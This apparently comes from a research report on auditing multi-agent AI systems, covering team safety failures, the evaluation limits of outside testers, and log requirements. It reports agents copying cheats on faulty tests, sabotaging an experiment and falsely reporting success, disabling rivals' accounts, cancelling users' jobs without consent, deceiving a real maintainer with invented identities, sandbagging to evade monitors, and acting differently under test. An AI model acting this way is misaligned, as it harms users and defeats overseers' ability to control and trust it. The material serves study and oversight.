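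The researchers also had agents build a news recommender, which had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Its safety score was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how far the team's average score fell below the single agent's:

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
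|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An auditor could not have predicted how a team of a model's copies would behave from how well the model behaved alone. Even a good result from one team would have been a poor predictor of another team's behavior.

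Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Teams generally did these things less often. The coders tended to work only on their own modules, which is a sensible way to follow instructions but leaves nobody looking after the whole program.

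Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so this result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. For the recommender, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap, so the explanation fits less well there.

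Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any module, and to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these changes raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 32 points on average, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the written requirements alone. On the recommender, the combination added 8.5 points, while the lead alone made almost no difference.

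In these experiments, the program could still miss most of the patients it was meant to identify even when a second agent reviewed every module. That should worry auditors, because this kind of review looks like a well-designed control, and an auditor could confirm from the logs that each review took place.

### How one cheat spreads

The sepsis teams neglected a problem that was nobody's specific responsibility. In Vaid's coding experiments, described earlier, agents often broke an explicit rule after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The series had 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid set the design and predictions for each experiment in advance.

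Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file, almost always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

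A plausible reason is that the file still contained working code, so a rejected cheat showed other agents how to pass the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar recent case in which OpenAI's agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. An auditor who posts a finding beside the offending work without removing it may teach other agents the method.

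Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label. When the same message came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no work carried a label. Among the remaining agents, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

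The habit did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents worked on a new problem in the same conversation, starting with an empty file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Clearing an agent's memory may therefore help, but it also removes context the agent needs for its work.

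Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, but agents also cheated without one. In live teams told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to see.

The networks and most of the other experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat, but that does not mean Claude models are safe in general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

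### One agent for each user

Srinivasan's and Vaid's agents worked for the same side, but the manufacturer's purchasing agent also deals with agents that serve other people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when users with different goals share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a group food order or travel booking, and a queue of code changes with a deadline. In each scenario, they compared one agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other.

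The shared agent generally did better. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings:

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

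In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of four running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Claude Opus 5 never did. The researchers used a language model to classify whether there was consent, and did not check its classifications against people's judgements.

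The group orders show why a message log can mislead an auditor. In at least 94% of the completed runs, somebody had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent acted, its context contained the request in only 47% to 67% of those runs. An auditor who found the message in the log might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

Paliskara and colleagues fixed part of this problem with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 runs with this block, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. When they let only a lead agent place the order, the figure was 47%, hardly better than changing nothing. Yet a lead agent improved the results of Claude teams of every size in the computing-budget setting, so an auditor cannot assume that a control that works in one multi-agent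 system will work in another.

Separate agents do not always do worse than a shared agent. In the clinic, more specific instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. This does not show that teams are better, because the shared agent did not get more specific instructions. It does show that poor instructions can cause teams to do worse.

Conflicting instructions can do more damage. Anthropic told three agents to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction would have passed a review on its own. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and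 Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

A single shared agent is not a realistic remedy for the manufacturer, because it would have to negotiate for the buyer and all three suppliers at once, with access to each one's price limit. The companies could more easily agree on narrower measures, such as requiring an agent to read all its messages before it commits to an order.

### What an auditor can conclude from separate examinations

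Suppose an auditor has examined the purchasing agent and the payment agent separately and found no problems. The auditor can report what each agent has access to and how it behaved in its own tests. To reach a conclusion about the pair, the auditor must first list what the two can do together. That list should cover every agent that can influence another, including through shared files. The auditor can then look for dangerous combinations across the whole group and check that there is an independent safeguard against each.

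Agents can fail together without being linked. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents and people received the same warning about a route. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, which left them all worse off. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The researchers attribute this to the combination of similar models and shared information. If the manufacturer ran one purchasing agent for each of its factories, a single report of a bearings shortage could make all the agents stockpile at once.

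The auditor should also test the agents together, with realistic shared files. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. For example, the auditor could add a settled but unmatched invoice to a copy of the manufacturer's ledger and check whether the payment agent pays the next unmatched invoice. The auditor could also plant a false change of bank details, or a fault that spans both agents' work, and see whether either agent reports it. The auditor cannot test every combination of agents and conditions, so they would have to choose the riskiest.

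Somebody should be responsible for the whole result. In a company, this could be a person. The sepsis experiments suggest asking who has this responsibility, whether they can see the finished output, and whether they have the authority to change any part of it. Listing an owner for each agent is not enough, because every coder on the sepsis teams had a clearly assigned module.

The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to a company's own agents. The researchers chose incompatible goals, faulty tests and scarce resources because such conditions expose differences between individual agents and groups, and conditions in ordinary purchasing may be much milder. Many companies may not face the problem in this form yet, since Reid and colleagues found that few of the businesses they consulted in mid-2026 deliberately connect their agents. But they note that agents working for different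 people in the same company can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company may have a multi-agent system without planning one.

NIST plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and multi-agent systems. Even with better guidance, an auditor cannot rely on tests of another company's agents, because models differ greatly.

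## How much testing by outside evaluators can rule out

AI developers sometimes let outside evaluators test their models. The evaluators put an agent in a set of situations, run it many times and count how often it fails. This works well for finding out what an agent can do, but poorly for showing that it will almost never do something. Evaluators need a huge number of runs without a failure to support a very low failure rate, and interactions between agents multiply that number. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual.

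### From scenario to report

An evaluator agrees with the developer on which version of the model to test and what access the evaluator will have. The evaluator then writes scenarios, runs the agent through each one repeatedly, scores the runs and reports the results.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in detail. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so it was not an independent evaluation, but the steps are the same. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would change what a model can say about itself. The project lead has overruled the agent and scheduled the experiment for that night, but the agent can still edit the files. An automated auditor ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Another model, GPT-5.5, then read each transcript and sorted it into a category such as covert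 sabotage or compliance.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did.

Those ten clean results are weak evidence. A model with 20 clean runs could still commit covert sabotage up to 14% of the time in this scenario, by the formula given earlier. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the limit to 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten models. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. They also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have led another model to commit sabotage.

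### What evaluators get to see

The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on the access they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where evaluators send inputs and read outputs, from grey-box access to part of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to materials such as source code, logs and company documents.

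| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read the answers | Whether the agent failed on those inputs |
| Transcripts | Also read the written reasoning and tool calls | How it failed, and whether it wrote that it suspected a test |
| Model internals | Measure or change the model's internal activity, or retrain it | Whether it recognised a test without writing so, and whether it has hidden abilities |
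| Staff and documents | Question developers and read their test results and training details | Whether the developer's own tests were sound, and what nobody tested |

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that query-only access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and query-only tests had proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

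Some evaluators now get considerably more than query access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can test models with the developers' safety filters switched off. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate several incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers still decide what access to give, and that outsiders can often only query the model.

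Models' written reasoning has also become less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get access to models' internal activity and the same tools as the developer's own testers.

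Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising the work takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface while the model stays on the company's servers.

Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists three days for GPT-6 Astra, with the model's reasoning visible for only two. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

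Outside evaluators can also review a developer's documents. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, and check whether the results support the conclusions. A document review could reveal a gap like Anthropic's missing filters, but on its own it will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

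### How many clean runs a rare failure takes

By the formula for clean samples, an evaluator needs about 300,000 independent runs with no failures to support a claim that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs. If the test plan allows one failure, the evaluator needs about 474,000 runs.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 can still matter. If the pump manufacturer's payment agent handled 1,000 invoices a day, it would make three or four wrong payments a year at that rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the payments are.

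Scoring the runs may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If a simulated invoice takes ten minutes, 300,000 of them take 50,000 hours, but 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in about two days. Nobody will read 300,000 transcripts, so another model has to judge them. If the judge misses half of all failures, the evaluator needs twice as many runs. If it wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, people have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

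Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing could not establish the reliability required of software that controls aircraft. The usual target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record predicts little. Suppose software has run for t hours without failing, and the observer started with no information about its failure rate. Under a standard way of modelling that ignorance, the probability that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A year without failure therefore gives only even odds of a second, unless there is other evidence, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse.

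Access to a model's internals can sometimes reduce the number of test runs needed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities may spot an unlikely harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it. This works best for a single answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on what came before, and the evaluator cannot calculate the probability of every path.

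### Combinations of agents

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so an evaluator may also have to test combinations. A company with 20 types of agent has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three:

| What the evaluator tests | Combinations | Total at 300 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 20 | 6,000 |
| Pairs | 190 | 57,000 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 | 342,000 |

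Testing each pairwise combination 300 times without a failure supports only the conclusion that each one's failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 for every combination would take 57 million runs in total.

The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so a pair that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. To be 95% confident that all 190 pairs fail less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs about 820 runs of each pair without a failure, or roughly 156,000 runs in total.

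These totals assume that every agent can affect every other. If the evaluator can show that two agents share no messages, files or markets, it doesn't need to test that pair. Small systems are also manageable. The pump manufacturer's five agents form 26 groups of two or more, which would take 7,800 runs at 300 per group. The evaluator could instead run all five together, but rare interactions between two of them might then hardly ever occur.

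### Unauthorised actions in the UK's tests

In July 2026, AISI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
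|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the environment that isolated it from AISI's other systems.

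The figures do not measure how often these models would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, although agents with correct instructions also went outside it. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

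Outside experts interpret the result differently. In Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the agents were asked to hack and did so, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because several developers' models have behaved similarly. Both views fit the data, since the permissive set-up made the actions possible but nobody instructed the agents to deceive a real maintainer.

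### Why real runs count for less

The calculation of 300,000 runs assumes that the runs are independent. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine affected Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent discoveries of the same behaviour, so 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of its rate.

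Clean runs can depend on one another too. Suppose an evaluator writes 3,000 invoices and runs the payment agent on each one 100 times. If the agent always treats the same invoice identically, the 300,000 runs contain only 3,000 independent results and support a limit of one in 1,000, not one in 100,000. Real agents vary somewhat, so the true limit lies between those figures. It also applies only if the evaluator's invoices are a random sample of those the agent will process at work, which invented scenarios rarely are.

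Updates also reduce the value of past test runs. If the provider replaces the model every month, the evaluator has to repeat the tests each time or argue that the change does not matter. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a lot even during the 20 business days before its release. If it does, longer access gives the evaluator better results, but for a version that differs from the one released.

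The manufacturer's evaluator also does not know which agents the suppliers will use. The evaluator can build substitutes, but results from these may not carry over to the real agents. AISI faced a similar gap when it tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability on networks with no penalty for setting off security alerts. It said it could not be sure from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

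A hostile supplier is worse than an unknown one because an attacker does not choose messages at random. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Astra resisted in 99.79% of cases, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, but about one attempt in 480 still worked. A supplier who can send unlimited messages can keep trying until one works, then reuse it.

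### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

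This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but the evidence is mixed on whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of an older model, o3, to remove passages in which it suspected a test, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

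Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the sabotage scenario are also inconclusive. The model covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

Evaluators may be unable to rely on a good result if they don't know how much the model's suspicion of being tested affected it. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it suspected a test. Because of this and the three-day limit on testing, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When it tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research had earlier declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

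Developers try to reduce the problem with more realistic tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Tasks from real work should contain fewer signs of a test, so this comparison is more informative than one based on invented scenarios. The number of tasks still limits the conclusion, because even if Astra had received no flags, 54,000 independent runs would support only a flag rate below one in 18,000. OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

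Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases for Mythos Preview, and internal signs without written ones in 6.5%. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness, which it does not always express. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

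If a model still behaves well under this treatment, that is stronger evidence than passing a test alone. But the model may still recognise the test, because researchers may have found only some of the relevant patterns. Outside evaluators cannot repeat the experiment without access to the model's internals.

Evaluators who lack that access can make narrower claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit procedure that produces a restricted claim instead of a score when a model may behave differently in tests and in use. For the payment agent, an evaluator might report that a named version paid no fraudulent invoices in 3,000 simulated runs and wrote in 40% of them that it suspected a test. A bank could rely on that statement but could not treat it as a prediction about next month's invoices.

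### What testing does well

One well-documented run is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Mythos 5 inventing identities is reason enough to monitor agents with internet access more closely, even if nobody knows how often it would do so. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions during a test, along with tighter network controls. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, citing increased uncertainty.

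Tests are also useful for comparing versions, because both versions face the same scenarios and the same judge. The manufacturer could test each update to its payment agent on a fixed set of invoices before accepting it. Detecting a large change takes few runs, but an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one requires roughly 430 runs of each version. The evaluator should also compare how often each version identifies a scenario as a possible test, since an apparent improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

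Testing is strongest when it checks a specific safeguard. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its software blocks any payment to an account that is not in the supplier's signed contract. The evaluator can bypass the agent and send forbidden payments straight to the software. If the block is ordinary code with fixed rules, it will not behave differently because it is being tested, and the evaluator does not need to repeat the same request 300,000 times. But the evaluator still has to try every route to the bank account, including any the manufacturer did not list.

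## What a record of agent actions must contain

Even a well-tested payment agent may have paid the wrong account on a given day, and an auditor needs a record from that day to find out. Most software keeps logs, but a log can list thousands of tool calls and still omit the one detail that determines whether an agent broke a rule. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict.

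### Five conditions

Their verdict has five parts: the action, the circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part places a condition on the record:

| Condition | What the auditor needs to know | How the pump manufacturer's record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | It shows that the payment agent made a payment, but omits the amount and the account |
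| Coverage of the whole run | What led up to the action | It omits an earlier attempt that software blocked |
| Checkable policies | Whether the action complied | It has no field for a manager's approval |
| Attributable responsibility | Who or what caused the action | It names the payment agent, but omits the agent that changed the bank details |
| Protected evidence | Whether the record is genuine | An engineer can edit it without leaving a trace |

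The record needs to contain the actions that a rule might cover, such as tool calls, file changes, database queries, approvals and handoffs of tasks between agents. It does not need every internal step of the model. Nian and colleagues separately measure how many of these actions appear in the record and how much detail it keeps about each one. A log with an entry for every payment has perfect coverage, but if each entry contains only the name of the payment tool, nobody can reconstruct the payments from it.

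The record must include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose the payment agent tries to pay an invoice for €30,000, and software blocks the payment because no order matches. The agent then requests an order from the purchasing agent, which creates one after the fact, and the second attempt succeeds. A log of completed payments would show only an invoice that matched an order.

If a log contains no blocked attempts, there may have been none, or the software may not have recorded them. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase of a run, such as an approval or a retry, could help distinguish these cases, but they treat this as an open problem.

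Responsibility is harder to record when several agents contribute to a result. If three sales agents drift towards the same high price, no single chain of instructions leads to it, and the auditor has to map which agents influenced which. Nian and colleagues point out that a typical trace shows what each step did but omits what the step relied on. In the group orders described earlier, the agent that placed the order had often received a request that was missing from its context when it acted. The record therefore needs to preserve what was in each agent's context when it acted, including the version of any shared file. If the agents come from several companies, the auditor would also have to link the companies' records.

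### One missing field

Here is a sample entry for an order by the purchasing agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 May, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, instructions version 31, model version of 2 May |
| Started by | Stock alert 118, bearings |
| Agent's input | Stored copy 9046, including three suppliers' quotes |
| Action | Place order |
| Details | Supplier B, 400 bearings, €62,000 |
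| Result | Supplier accepted, order 7731 |

This is more detail than many logs contain, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the order complied with the manufacturer's rule that a manager must approve any order above €50,000. A million more entries in the same format would not help. The manufacturer needs to add an approval field, and the verdict then depends on what the field contains:

| Approval field | Verdict |
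|---|---|
| Manager 14 approved €62,000 to supplier B at 10:39 | Complied |
| Manager 14 approved €26,000 to supplier B at 10:39 | Broke the rule |
| None | Broke the rule |
| The record has no such field | Undecidable |

The two bottom rows are easy to confuse. An approval field that reads "none" is evidence that nobody approved the order, if the software fills in the field reliably. If there is no approval field, the auditor has no evidence either way. The value should also come from the approval system, because an approval that the purchasing agent enters is only the agent's claim.

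Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let π be a rule and F(π) the set of fields needed to decide it. Let F(s, L) be the fields that the log L preserves about a step s. An auditor can decide the rule only if

F(π) ⊆ F(s₁, L) ∪ F(s₂, L) ∪ … ∪ F(sₙ, L)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps that could supply evidence, including approval steps. If even one required field is missing from every one of these steps, the condition fails and the verdict is "undecidable". This is the whole proof, and Nian and colleagues say themselves that the result is not deep. But it has a practical consequence, because whoever chooses the log's fields also determines which rules an auditor will be able to check later.

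In practice, the proposition is slightly too strict. An auditor can clear an €8,000 order without an approval field because the rule does not apply to it, so the log needs that field only for large orders. The missing evidence may also exist elsewhere, such as in the manager's email. If the auditor finds it there, the email in effect becomes part of the log.

The proposition also explains why the split order from earlier is hard to catch. Suppose the manufacturer changes its rule so that two orders for the same need count as one. If the purchasing agent splits an €80,000 purchase of bearings into two equal orders, an auditor can apply the new rule only if the record links both orders to the same need. The "Started by" field in the sample entry provides that link, because it would show the same stock alert for both orders. Without that field, the auditor would have to guess from the dates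 and the goods.

A computer can use recorded fields, such as approvals and stock alerts, to check what Nian and colleagues call structural policies. It cannot use those fields to check a policy such as "The agent must get a fair price." The manufacturer could replace part of that policy with a structural rule, such as requiring three quotes for every order, but all three quotes could still be too high.

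### Protecting the record

An approval field is useless as evidence if someone can fill it in after the auditor calls. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record in four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage system accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones |
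| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks its link to the next one |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the record without relying on the system that produced it |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

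hash of entry i = H(contents of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

The table shows three entries with invented, shortened hashes. Real ones from the common method SHA-256 have 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quote accepted, supplier B, €62,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Order 7731 placed, approval: none | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Supplier confirmed order 7731 | b94a | 20f6 |

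Suppose an engineer changes "approval: none" in entry 2 to "approval: manager 14". This changes the hash of entry 2, perhaps to e35d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b94a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that the two do not match.

A careful engineer would recalculate the hash of entry 2, insert it into entry 3, and continue to the end of the log, leaving the altered chain consistent. To detect this, the auditor needs an older hash that the engineer could not change. The manufacturer could, for example, send the auditor the latest hash every night. Each hash depends on every earlier entry, so a single hash is enough to detect changes anywhere in the log up to that point. It also exposes the removal of entries from the end, which otherwise leaves a shorter chain with no broken links.

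A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manufacturer that holds the secret key could still alter the record and sign it again, so the signature's value depends on who holds that key.

None of these levels ensures that an entry is true. If the software writes "approval: manager 14" when nobody approved anything, the chain will preserve the false entry. Protection added later also does not cover the past. Nian and colleagues explain that signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signing. If the manufacturer signs its March records in June, an auditor still cannot tell whether anyone changed them in April or May.

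### Evidence that such records are missing, and practical

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all from tools that members of the team built. Nobody has yet used the five conditions in a complete audit of a working system.

The scan mentioned earlier used security flaws in six open-source agent projects as a proxy for poor records. It produced 617 findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

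The scan did not examine any records, and the number of real flaws is uncertain because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those 615 arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the other six projects may have a much lower rate of false alarms. Several of the six are research projects, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or a manufacturer runs.

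The second, stronger piece of evidence shows that delay is a weak reason not to keep protected records. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool's name, its full inputs and output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, these steps took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, they would add less than half a second to a task with 50 tool calls, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for a single response.

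The time does not include waiting for a person to approve a call. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a payment agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would be interrupted about 12 times. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected those attacks, and a real attacker would look for others. The record only partly solves the problem of responsibility, because it shows which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation before it. An action that reaches the bank by a route Aegis does not intercept would leave no entry.

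In a third study, researchers tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. They altered how agents choose words so that each agent's text carried a faint statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. When the researchers removed every identifier, it scored only 22% to 24% on attribution, though other methods scored at most about 4%.

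A score that low would not justify blaming a particular agent. The method also works only if someone built the pattern in beforehand, and the manufacturer could not count on that for its suppliers' agents. It identifies who wrote a text, but it cannot show whether a manager approved an order or restore an entry that someone changed. The tests covered only accidental damage to the evidence, so it is unknown how well the method survives a deliberate attempt to remove the pattern.

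For now, Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card", in which they answer one question about each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The manufacturer could ask its software vendor for one. According to the sample card for Aegis, it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

### Whether to keep the agent's written reasoning

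Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, argues that an audit trail should preserve this reasoning, because a company needs to know why an agent acted as well as what it did. However, the log entries in the proposal's short code sample have fields for the time, session, action and phase, but none for the reasoning or the request that started the action.

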